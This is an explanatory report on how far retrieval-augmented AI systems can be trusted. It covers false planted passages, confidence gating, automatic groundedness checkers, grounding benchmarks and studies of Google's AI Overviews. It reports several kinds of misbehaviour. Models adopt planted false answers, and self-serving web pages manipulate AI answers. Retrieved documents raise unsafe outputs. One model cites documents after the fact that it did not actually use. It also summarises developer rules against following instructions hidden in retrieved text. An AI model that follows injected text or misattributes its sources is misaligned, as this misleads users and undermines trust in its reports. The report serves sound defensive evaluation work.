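If a system can answer 200 questions correctly and gives the planted answer to 40 of them after the edit, its misleading rate is 20%. The rate excludes errors the system would have made anyway and wrong answers other than the planted one.

Each system worked under two instructions. The strict one told it to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken. The soft one allowed it to use the documents but told it to prefer its own knowledge if they conflicted with well-known facts. The researchers also placed the false statement near the beginning, middle or end of the passage. The table gives average misleading rates over the three positions, for one set of trivia questions and for English-language medical exam questions:

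| Systems | Trivia, strict | Trivia, soft | Medical, strict | Medical, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial or other hosted models | 21.9% | 9.8% | 24.0% | 11.1% |
| Four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Four models trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% | 49.9% | 40.1% |

Every system followed false statements more often under the strict instruction. The average increase across the fifteen systems was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on the three general question sets. The models trained to search were the easiest to mislead, perhaps because their training rewards relying on what they find, but the comparison can't establish the cause.

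The medical test used 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese exam questions, and the planted answer was one of the exam's wrong options. GPT-5.6 answered 912 of the English questions correctly without documents. It switched to the planted option on 21.4% of those questions under the strict instruction and on 9.8% under the soft one. The results in Chinese were similar.

The position of the false statement had a smaller effect. On the trivia questions, the average misleading rate under the strict instruction was 37.0% when the statement came near the end of the passage, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. Not every model showed this order. A separate check on two models confirmed that false statements near the end misled them more often than those in the middle under the strict instruction, but the differences under the soft instruction could have been due to chance.

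Six people checked a sample of 1,000 edits and found 88.1% sound. Leaving out the faulty edits widened the gap between the two instructions from 12.3 to 12.8 points, so faulty edits do not explain the gap.

The rates in the table are much lower than the 98% or 99% at which leading models repeated a single false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's study, probably because the longer texts could still contain clues to the true answer. A whole page written around a false claim could therefore mislead models more often than the table shows.

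The strict instruction brought no clear benefit in return when Zhou and colleagues tested two small models on 500 trivia questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the misleading rate from 50.5% to 64.5%. On questions the model had got wrong without documents, a correct passage led it to the right answer 72.4% of the time under the soft instruction and 70.4% under the strict one, a difference that could be due to chance. The result for Qwen3-8B was similar.

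This seems to be strong evidence for the soft instruction on questions like trivia, whose answers rarely change. But after a footballer moves to a new club, a model that favors well-known facts will still name the old one. The test did not include changed facts, so it measured the errors the soft instruction prevents but not this one, which is its main drawback.

### When the model has no answer of its own

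Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, published a blog post ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, based on a South Dakota championship he had invented. A day later, Google's AI Overview listed him first and cited his victory, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article. Google replied that its ranking and safety protections keep the overwhelming majority of spam out of its results, and that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't make.

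Google is right that few people search for this, but a model probably has no stored answer to such an unusual question, so the false page has nothing to contradict. ClashEval's figures for false pages and the misleading rate both exclude such cases, because they cover only questions that the model can answer by itself. The soft instruction would not have helped either. To treat Germain's post as doubtful, a system would have to check who wrote it and whether anyone else had reported the championship.

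Obscure commercial questions have the same weakness, and someone stands to gain from exploiting it. Germain described a study of searches for the best product in a category to Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). He said that in roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first.

### Obedience or scepticism

A model that always follows its retrieved documents avoids relying on outdated knowledge from training, but it repeats any errors in those documents. A sceptical model catches some of those errors but also rejects correct updates. Which policy is better depends on how often the documents are wrong when they disagree with the model.

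Let w be the share of conflicts in which the passage is wrong and the stored answer is right. In the remaining conflicts, the passage is right. If the model follows the passage with probability f in both cases, then

P(wrong answer in a conflict) = (1 − w) · (1 − f) + w · f

Suppose the retrieved passage is wrong in 10 of 100 conflicts with the model's own answer. A model that follows the passage 80% of the time rejects 18 of the 90 correct passages and accepts 8 of the 10 wrong ones, making 26 errors. Always following the passage gives 10 errors, and following it half the time gives 50. If the passage is wrong in 60 of the 100 conflicts, always following it gives 60 errors and always ignoring it gives 40. A model that can't tell correct passages from wrong ones should therefore always follow them when fewer than half of the conflicting passages are wrong.

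For a shop that maintains its own help pages, w should be small. The model has no better source for the shop's rules, so the strict instruction makes sense. If the model always follows the retrieved page, its error rate in conflicts is w, and the safety case depends on the quality of the pages. The shop has to show how it catches typing errors and deletes old pages, which are ordinary editorial tasks that it can audit.

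A web search assistant can't make that case, because w varies from topic to topic and nobody knows its value. It needs a model that follows correct pages more often than false ones. Models vary in this ability, as Claude Opus and GPT-4o did in ClashEval, so an operator can test for it when choosing one.

### What developers' rules say about retrieved text

The companies that train the models have published rules on how much authority retrieved text should have. These rules mostly concern instructions hidden in the text. If a web page contains the sentence "Tell the user to buy this product", the model should not obey it.

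*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guide to the behaviour of its Claude models, classes search results and documents as "conversational inputs". Under this guide, Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of content from low-quality websites.

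OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose core, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is a chain of command that settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, classed quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data and required the model to treat instructions in them as information. The 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, put untrusted data last in the order of authority and required the model to ignore it by default. This can only apply to instructions, since a model that ignored the facts in search results could not use them to answer questions.

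OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August and October. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October revision reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Releasebot's summary in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mentions new guidance on context and memory but no change to the rule on untrusted text.

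The two companies take much the same position on instructions, and Anthropic adds a general standard for judging sources. But a rule about instructions does not protect against false facts, because a statement like "Refunds within 41 days" contains no command. The prompt template that Zhou and colleagues published already includes a direction to treat passages as evidence rather than as instructions, and the systems still adopted planted answers. The deployer, who writes the strict or soft instruction, largely decides whether the model should believe a retrieved claim that conflicts with its stored knowledge.

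### Ranking the sources

One way to reduce w is to search better documents. In November 2026, according to Releasebot, OpenAI began offering developers versions of its models for healthcare that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. An index like this excludes blog posts about invented championships, but it can still contain typing errors from approved sources and guidelines that have become outdated since they were added.

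Another option is to prompt the model to judge how reliable the retrieved passages are. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o three passages per question and told it to choose the most reliable information if they conflicted. Without passages, GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 100 questions about common misconceptions. It got 41.9% of those 74 wrong when one of the three passages was false, and 56.8% when all three were false.

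These rates overstate the harm from false passages, because GPT-4o also got 37.8% wrong with three passages from Wikipedia. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatic search had returned noisy or incomplete text. One false passage raised the error rate by only about 4 points, or three questions, which is too few to prove much. But the instruction clearly did not restore the correct answers that GPT-4o could already give. The passages were plain text, so content and style were the only clues to their reliability, and the false ones imitated an encyclopedia.

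The wrong answers also sounded more certain. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average with three false passages than with the Wikipedia passages. One person assigned these ratings, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but readers can't count on wrong answers to sound hesitant.

Comparing several documents works better, but it also makes models less likely to follow correct ones. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. The rate at which it followed correct documents fell slightly, from 90.3% to 86.8%, while Claude Opus's fell from 90.1% to 77.8%. More documents help only if they are independent, because five pages that copied the same wrong dose from one source would look like agreement.

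### Choosing the more confident answer

A model tends to resist false pages more when it was already confident in its own answer, and confidence gating makes use of this. The software asks the model each question twice, once with the document and once without, and keeps the answer to which the model gave the higher probability. Wu and colleagues found that answers based on a document almost always had high probabilities, so their improved version compares percentiles. It keeps the answer given without the document if that answer's probability ranks higher among all answers given without documents than the other answer's probability ranks among all answers given with them.

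For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a false document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while errors from sticking to a wrong stored answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Both figures are shares of a total in which false and correct documents have equal weight, so they have to be doubled to give the rate for each kind of document:

| GPT-4o | Without gating | With gating |
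|---|---|---|
| Adopts the answer of a false document | 60.8% | 21.4% |
| Keeps a wrong stored answer despite a correct document | 4.2% | 17.0% |

Gating reduces total errors only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. It is clearly worthwhile when false and correct documents are equally common. But if the document is wrong in only 10 of 100 conflicts, gating raises GPT-4o's total from about 10 errors to 17. Errors fall from about 6 to 2 when the document is wrong, but rise from about 4 to 15 when it is correct. A shop with well-kept pages is therefore better off without gating, because its documents are rarely wrong.

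Gating also relies on confident answers being more likely to be right. On the drug questions, GPT-4o gave its own answers an average probability of 81.8%, but only 57.8% of them were correct. Confidence is an even less reliable guide for facts that have changed, because the model may have learned the old value from thousands of texts and give it very confidently. The method also needs word probabilities, which not every supplier provides, and Wu and colleagues could test it on only three of their six models.

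### Showing the disagreement

The software can also tell the reader about the conflict without resolving it, so no one has to trust the model to pick the right answer. The shop's assistant might write, "Our refund page lists 41 days, but I expected a different number, so I am asking a colleague to confirm."

ClashEval, RAG-Stress and Yigit-Sert's test don't show how well reporting a conflict works, because they all scored a single answer. Zhou and colleagues even told the systems not to list competing answers. Some of the models that adopted a planted answer might have mentioned the conflict if the prompt had allowed it.

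A deployer can detect conflicts without relying on the model to report them. As in gating, the software can run the question with and without the passage, then send the case to a person if the answers differ. In the earlier worked example, staff would have to review the 475 conflicts, plus any cases in which the model merely guesses differently without a passage. Those cases could be far more numerous.

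Most of these alerts would be false alarms, because the shop's page is usually right and the model is out of date. After a rule change, nearly every refund question would trigger an alert. The shop can reduce the work by grouping alerts by page. An employee then checks the refund page once and either corrects "41" or confirms the new rule for all later customers.

Double-checking does not reliably catch a planted page on a subject the model knows nothing about, so readers need to see where the claim comes from. Germain told Scientific American that people who find his claim on his own website can allow for his bias, which is harder when an AI system repeats the claim as fact. A sentence such as "According to Germain's own blog, he won the championship" would help readers allow for that bias.

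### Harmful answers from harmless documents

Retrieved documents can make a model more likely to give unsafe answers even when the documents contain no errors. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a crime, but mostly test this without retrieved documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. An automated judge classed 0.3% of Llama-3-8B's answers as unsafe without the documents and 9.2% with them.

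Harmful documents account for only a small part of the increase. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer, yet 7.9% of Llama-3-8B's answers in those cases were unsafe. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. An and colleagues found that models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use and also added dangerous details from stored knowledge, even though they were instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources differs too much from the situations in which the models learned to refuse.

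In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by choosing which documents the models received. All five open models they tested gave harmful answers most often when a document contained the requested information. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, three models fell to about their normal rate or below, one stayed slightly above it, and Qwen-2.5-7B stayed clearly above it. Random documents produced the fewest harmful answers, so the extra text alone was not the cause.

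The effect of harmless documents therefore depends on the model, and both studies used mostly small or older models. A supplier's refusal rates may not hold once the model is connected to search, so an operator should repeat the refusal tests with the real document collection.

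## Checking answers against their sources before anyone acts on them

Some answers will be wrong whatever search, model and instructions an organization chooses. Before anyone acts on an answer, the reader or a program can compare it with its sources. A reader usually starts with the citation.

### What a citation can show

If the assistant writes "Refunds within 14 days" and links to the current help page, anyone can confirm that the page supports the sentence. It is harder to tell whether the model drew the sentence from that page. Wallat and colleagues point out that a link the software attaches to a finished answer can't reflect how the model arrived at it. Citations that the model writes as part of the answer may reflect where the answer came from, but they aren't guaranteed to.

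Wallat and colleagues tested a model that writes its own citations, because such a model is more likely to cite faithfully. They gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, five Wikipedia passages for each question. From its answers they took phrases that carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of a different document, and asked the questions again. The added words had no factual context, so a model that cites what it used should not have cited the altered document for them.

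The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases in which the model repeated the original phrase, which it did 63% to 70% of the time. The researchers call this behaviour post-rationalisation, meaning that the model answers from stored knowledge and then finds a document that seems to fit.

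The 57% is the highest of three results from a single model, and it doesn't prove that the answers came from stored knowledge. The model may have taken "Emperor penguin" from the genuine passage and then linked to the altered one because the words matched. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to examine the model's internal states to verify an assumption behind their test.

Checking whether a source supports an answer is easier, and it would catch many stale answers. When Walters and colleagues asked models open questions and requested a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer. For current answers, only 6 of 694 citations did. A program that read every cited page could therefore have caught most of the stale answers without identifying what produced them.

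### An automatic check, step by step

A groundedness checker is a program that makes this comparison for every answer. Suppose the shop's assistant has the whole refund page in its prompt and tells the customer with the jacket: "Refunds are only possible within 14 days of delivery. You can swap the jacket for store credit instead, and we pay the postage."

The checker first splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. For example, "We pay the postage" becomes "The shop pays the postage when a customer swaps an item for store credit." This step can go wrong because short statements omit a lot of context. In one of Wallat and colleagues' examples, the citation is attached only to the word "tallest", but the claim to check is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

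For each claim, the checker then looks for the part of the passages most likely to support it and judges whether that text entails the claim. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim.

| Claim | Closest text on the help page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds are only possible within 14 days | "You can return unworn clothing for a refund within 14 days of delivery" | Supported |
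| The customer can swap the jacket for store credit | "We exchange sale items but do not refund them" | Not supported |
| The shop pays the postage for a swap | None | Not supported |

The first verdict is wrong because the same page gives members 30 days. A checker that compares a claim only with the closest sentence will pass a claim that the rest of the page contradicts.

Finally, the software passes the answer, blocks it or rewrites it. Here it could delete the second sentence, but it should then check the new version, because removing a sentence can change the meaning of what remains.

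The example request in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* contains the finished answer, a list of labelled source texts and a citation threshold, but not the customer's question. A checker given only these inputs would have nothing to compare with the sources if the answer were "Yes, you can", so the assistant has to give answers that make sense without the question.

Leaving out the retrieved passages makes this check even less reliable. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models in which the last step decides whether to release an answer. In a controlled test, this step decided correctly 96.0% of the time with the retrieved evidence and 69.5% of the time without it, with everything else unchanged.

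### How many bad answers checkers catch

Checkers make mistakes in both directions, and a single accuracy figure hides the more dangerous kind. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared several language models, acting as checkers, with human ratings of 320 long answers. People had rated 252 of the answers as fully supported by the source document and 68 as not. The published precision and recall figures imply these counts:

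| Checker | Unsupported answers caught (of 68) | Supported answers flagged (of 252) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, revised prompt | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5, original prompt | 19 | 18 | 79.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of all the combinations tested, yet it missed 58 of the 68 unsupported answers. A program that approved every answer would have been 78.8% accurate, because that share of the answers was supported. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier what share of unsupported answers its checker catches and what share of supported ones it wrongly flags.

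The table also shows how much a checker's results depend on the wording of its instructions. With a slightly different prompt, GPT-5 caught 46 unsupported answers instead of 19, but its false alarms rose from 18 to 69. Cheng and colleagues chose the two checkers in the top rows for their benchmark, using a score that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers.

These checkers are from 2025 or earlier, and long answers are harder to check than short ones about refunds. But results from March 2026 also vary widely. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists a Vectara checker that raised no false alarms but caught only 26.9% of the bad answers. RT4CHART caught 71.8%, and 84.5% of its alerts were correct. The other three methods caught less than a quarter.

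Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has worked on a new checker. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe the company's original checker and say they developed the new one because current detection methods have limitations. The new checker guides a language model with examples of errors that people have labelled.

### What grounding benchmarks measure

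Grounding benchmarks use such checkers to compare the models that write the answers. Cheng and colleagues chose their two checkers for one of these benchmarks, FACTS Grounding. In it, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments), a task such as summarising the document, and an instruction to use only that document. A response fails if any of its claims lacks support in the document, or if the response is too vague to meet the request.

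In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, although it is newer than GPT-5.

A score of 74% is the share of responses in which every claim is supported, so the share of unsupported claims can be much smaller than a quarter. If a response contains 20 claims and each has an independent 98.5% chance of being supported, the whole response passes with probability 0.985²⁰, or about 74%. The score therefore can't be compared directly with claim-level figures, such as the 11.0% of claims in Google's summaries that were unsupported.

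The checkers' errors affect the ranking too. Cheng and colleagues average the scores of two checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because models tend to favour their own outputs. Both checkers also appear in the ranking, in second and third place. Those places may be deserved, and GPT-5.1's low score suggests that the checkers don't simply favour models from their own companies. Still, a shop shouldn't choose between models because of a gap of a few points.

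Vectara runs a hallucination leaderboard with a simpler task. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles using only the text provided. Vectara's checker scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When the current version started in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. Longer and more technical articles produced more errors. The rates depend on the checker's accuracy and exclude articles that a model declined to summarise, which Vectara reports separately.

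Newer models do well on a narrower test. In *HALC-Bench* (August 2026), Dilmegani asked 204 questions about figures that a long document did not contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented a figure. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing one 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%.

All three benchmarks supply the document, so none of them counts failed searches. They score whether the answer matches the document, so a model loses no points for repeating an outdated or false one. FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard also use unedited texts, which lets a model get credit for a claim it learned in training if the document supports it. A response can also pass while omitting an exception, as long as the document supports everything it includes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover fast-changing information, where retrieval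 matters most.

### Checking 10,000 answers

Suppose, for illustration, that the shop's assistant writes 10,000 answers and 250 of them contain an unsupported claim. If the checker catches 80% of those 250 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,750, it stops 200 unsupported answers, misses 50 and flags about 488 good ones.

The check cuts the share of unsupported answers among those that reach customers directly from 2.5% to 0.54%, or 50 of 9,312. But it still misses one unsupported answer in five, which is too many for even the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. Staff also have to handle the 688 flagged answers, only 29% of which are unsupported.

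At the error rates that Cheng and colleagues measured for GPT-5 with the revised prompt, the checker would stop 169 unsupported answers, miss 81 and flag about 2,670 good ones. Support answers are shorter than the ones in that test, so the shop's checker may do better, but the shop has to test this. To show with 95% confidence that the checker misses at most 10% of unsupported answers, the shop needs to test it on about 30 of them and find no misses. A random sample would need about 1,200 answers to include 30 unsupported ones, so writing faulty answers on purpose is quicker. These should resemble the assistant's real mistakes, because a checker that catches obvious fabrications may still miss an outdated number.

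### Mistakes that the checker shares

A catch rate of 80% is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose 200 of the 250 unsupported answers contain ordinary slips, such as the invented offer to pay postage, and the checker catches 90% of them, or 180. The other 50 repeat an old rule that the checker's own model also learned in training, and it catches only 40% of those, or 20. The total is again 200 out of 250.

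Then the shop changes many of its rules at once, and the second group grows from 50 to 500. The checker now catches 380 of 700 unsupported answers, or 54%, and misses 320. The checker is the same, but the errors it is bad at catching have become more common.

This can happen because most checkers are language models with stored knowledge. A checker comparing "30 days" in an answer with "14 days" in a passage has to follow the passage over that knowledge, as the assistant should have done. Walters and colleagues found that prompts that defeat one model often defeat others, which suggests that a checker from another company would help only partly. Difficult documents cause the same problem. The Gemini models in VELD-QA often cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, and a checker reading the same dense table may pick the same wrong value.

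The edited-page test also works on checkers. The tester gives the checker the edited page, which says 23 days, along with the answer "14 days", and sees whether it raises an alert. If the checker misses errors like this more often than it misses invented postage offers, its average catch rate overstates how often it catches errors caused by rule changes.

Even a perfect checker would approve "41 days" if the help page contained that typing error, because it can compare the answer only with the retrieved passages. Wallat and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can have a correct citation when the document itself is false. The checker would also approve an answer based on last year's refund page, or a 14-day answer when the search failed to return the exception for members. The shop can prevent such errors only by maintaining its pages and testing its search.

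### Do readers open the sources?

Citations let readers catch errors that the software misses, but Ding and colleagues' experiment with randomly chosen citations suggests that links can also raise trust among people who never open them. A shop can't infer from this experiment how many of its own customers will follow a link, so a safety case that relies on readers should use the shop's own click counts. If one customer in ten opened the source and everyone who did noticed the problem, 45 of the 50 unsupported answers that the checker missed would still go undetected.

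Users can also open every cited page without checking the answer. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer had two citations after the word "novel" and three after the title, which was already in the question, but none after "three months". A reader could follow all five without reaching a source for the length of the coma. Whether a company may leave the checking to its users is partly a legal question. In medicine, clinicians need to be able to review the basis of the advice they receive.

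### Quoting, declining and handing over

The shop could instead show the customer the text itself: "You can return unworn clothing for a refund within 14 days of delivery." The model only selects the passage, and the software copies it from the page. An ordinary text comparison can then confirm that the quotation is exact, without the errors a language model might make. The customer also sees the evidence without clicking a link.

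Walters and colleagues used a similar rule to grade citations. An AI marker could approve a citation only by quoting the exact words from the saved page, and a person made every unfavourable decision that required judgement. A shop could likewise send an answer automatically only if each claim comes with a quotation, and pass the rest to staff. Whether the claim follows from the quotation is still a matter of judgement.

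Quoting leaves more work to the customer, who has to realise that three weeks is longer than 14 days. A quoted sentence can also mislead if an exception comes two sentences later, so it is safer to show the complete section with its heading and date. Quoting is probably the best available control for questions that one rule on one page can answer. It works badly when the answer has to combine several documents, and it repeats any error in the source, such as "41 days" where the rule should say "14 days".

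Declining to answer can prevent many wrong answers with little loss of correct ones, at least with some models. In the web search part of the FACTS tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 answered similar shares of the questions correctly (64.6% and 65.0%), but GPT-4.1 declined only 3.7% while Claude declined 26.9%. GPT-4.1 therefore gave about 317 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and Claude about 81. A ranking by accuracy would place the two models almost level, but a shop that sends declined questions to its staff should prefer Claude.

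The format of the answer can help too. Most of Walters and colleagues' prompts required a final line giving one of a fixed set of verdicts, including "cannot verify". In a separate check, GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed false statements 17.5 percentage points less often when the prompt required this line. The option to decline may not be the only reason, since the line also forced the model to commit to a verdict. Neither measure helps when a model is confident in an outdated fact.

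Staff can catch errors using information that neither the model nor the checker has. An employee who knows that the refund period is 14 days will immediately notice an answer that gives it as 41. Review time depends mostly on the number of false alarms. At three minutes each, the 688 alerts in the worked example would take about 34 hours to review, and the roughly 2,840 alerts at GPT-5's measured error rates would take 142 hours. If most alerts are harmless, reviewers may start to approve them without reading closely, so each alert should show the doubtful claim next to the closest source passage.

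Reviewing alerts doesn't reveal what the checker missed. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary's system therefore records its decisions to release answers as well as to block them, with the evidence for each. The shop can then draw a random sample of released answers. In the worked example, about five in every 1,000 would be unsupported. Staff should compare the sample with the rules in force rather than with the linked pages, so that they also catch errors in the pages.

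## Search engines that write answers

Google can't approve each web page the way a shop approves its help pages, and no employee reads an AI Overview before it appears. More than 2 billion people see these summaries, most of them without having asked for one. Outside researchers have therefore had to measure how well retrieval works by running thousands of searches and checking the results. One analysis mainly measured whether the answers were correct, and another whether the cited pages supported them.

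### Accuracy on 4,326 searches

Oumi, a start-up that builds AI models, carried out the first analysis at the request of the New York Times. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI published with reference answers. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and converted it to text. GPT-5 then compared the text with the reference answer.

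Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The accuracy of Google's AI overviews rose from 85% to 91%, according to the New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, even if it also contained a false statement about something else. Chance can't explain a difference of that size in so many searches. Searching probably accounts for much of the accuracy, since Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own tests without search.

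Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's fact-checked version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions, are within about 3% of their SimpleQA scores. Errors in the reference answers would have affected both rounds, so they can't easily explain the improvement.

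The objection about realistic searches is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI included a question in SimpleQA only if at least one AI model had answered it incorrectly. The error rate on everyday searches is therefore probably lower than 9%. Oumi also didn't test whether people would have found more correct answers through ordinary search results.

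The newspaper combined the 9% error rate with Google's 5 trillion searches a year and arrived at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an overview. In spring 2026, only 13.7% of the trending US searches in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* did, which would reduce the estimate to about 7 million an hour. But the share is growing, at least in Germany. GoogleWatchBlog's *Googles AI-Overview wird zum Default* (2026) reports that the analytics firm SISTRIX found overviews for about 30% of the search terms it tracks in July and 57.9% on 6 November. (These figures count each term once, however often people search for it.)

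### Correct answers without full support

Oumi also used its own claim-checking model, HallOumi++, to check whether the linked sources supported each claim in the overviews. The New York Times reported that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their sources rose from 37% in October to 56% in February, so the answers became harder to verify even as their accuracy improved.

Webb's breakdown shows that this comparison rests on only 158 questions, those for which Oumi could reliably collect the overview and its citations in both rounds:

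| Result | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so the 37% and 56% are shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The 19-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 158 questions, but its exact size is uncertain.

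In a larger sample of 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the text they cited. The cited text supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in the overviews.

The checker saw only the fragments of text that Google's links pointed to. If the supporting sentence was further down the same page, the claim counted as unsupported. Webb also acknowledges that no one outside Google knows exactly what text Gemini receives, which may include sources that the overview doesn't list. So a claim counted as unsupported may still come from text Gemini was given, rather than from invention or stored knowledge.

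The AI judge also makes mistakes. A person checked HallOumi on a sample of 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The sample is too small to give a precise error rate, and Oumi has a commercial interest in the technology. But a steady error rate would distort both rounds in the same way, so it would not by itself produce the increase.

Webb suggests that models which reason before answering may hallucinate more, but Oumi didn't test this. Gemini 3 may also have more built-in knowledge and add facts that its sources don't contain. In the distillation experiment described earlier, accuracy similarly rose while the model used its documents less. A tester would have to change the pages Gemini receives to find out whether this happened at Google.

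### Answers that contradict a page on the screen

Late in 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story that mentioned the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. He searched Google to find out when Hogan had died. Google's AI overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Directly below it was a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death."

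The New York Times doesn't say whether the overview cited that article, so the model may never have received it. The false answer could have come from stored knowledge, an outdated page or the short snippets discussed earlier. Either way, Google's search had found the right evidence, and the reader saw that it contradicted the answer.

In another case, the overview contradicted a page it linked to. Google was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview said there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among 165 inductees. The model may have overlooked the name, or its input may have contained only part of the list. A statement that something is absent from a list is only safe if the model has the whole list.

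The Decoder describes a different kind of misreading. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, the system found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

Sometimes the sources don't settle the question. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the pages it cited, a Facebook post gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both years. With only these pages to go on, the model should have reported the disagreement or declined to answer. Cases like these illustrate how overviews fail, but a collection of striking errors can't be used to estimate how often they do.

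### Checking 98,020 claims

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* gives a rate for more typical searches, based on overviews collected from 13 March to 21 April 2026. The study's software entered 55,393 trending searches from the US version of Google Trends, each in a fresh browser with no search history. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. It could reach five verdicts:

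| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | The director Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m.; a source gave this time for 2025 |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film; one source dated it to 2023 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon; the sources described a flight past it |
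| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% | The AXS website sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. For 4.1% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the pages conflicted with each other. The retrievable text didn't address the other 7.0%.

Xu and colleagues tested their AI judge more thoroughly than Oumi did. Two people independently labelled 100 of its verdicts, 20 of each kind. After they settled their disagreements, their labels matched 98 of the judge's, and the judge was too generous in the other two. It made no mistakes in the 60 verdicts that counted against Google, but by the rule of three, up to about 5% of such verdicts could still be wrong.

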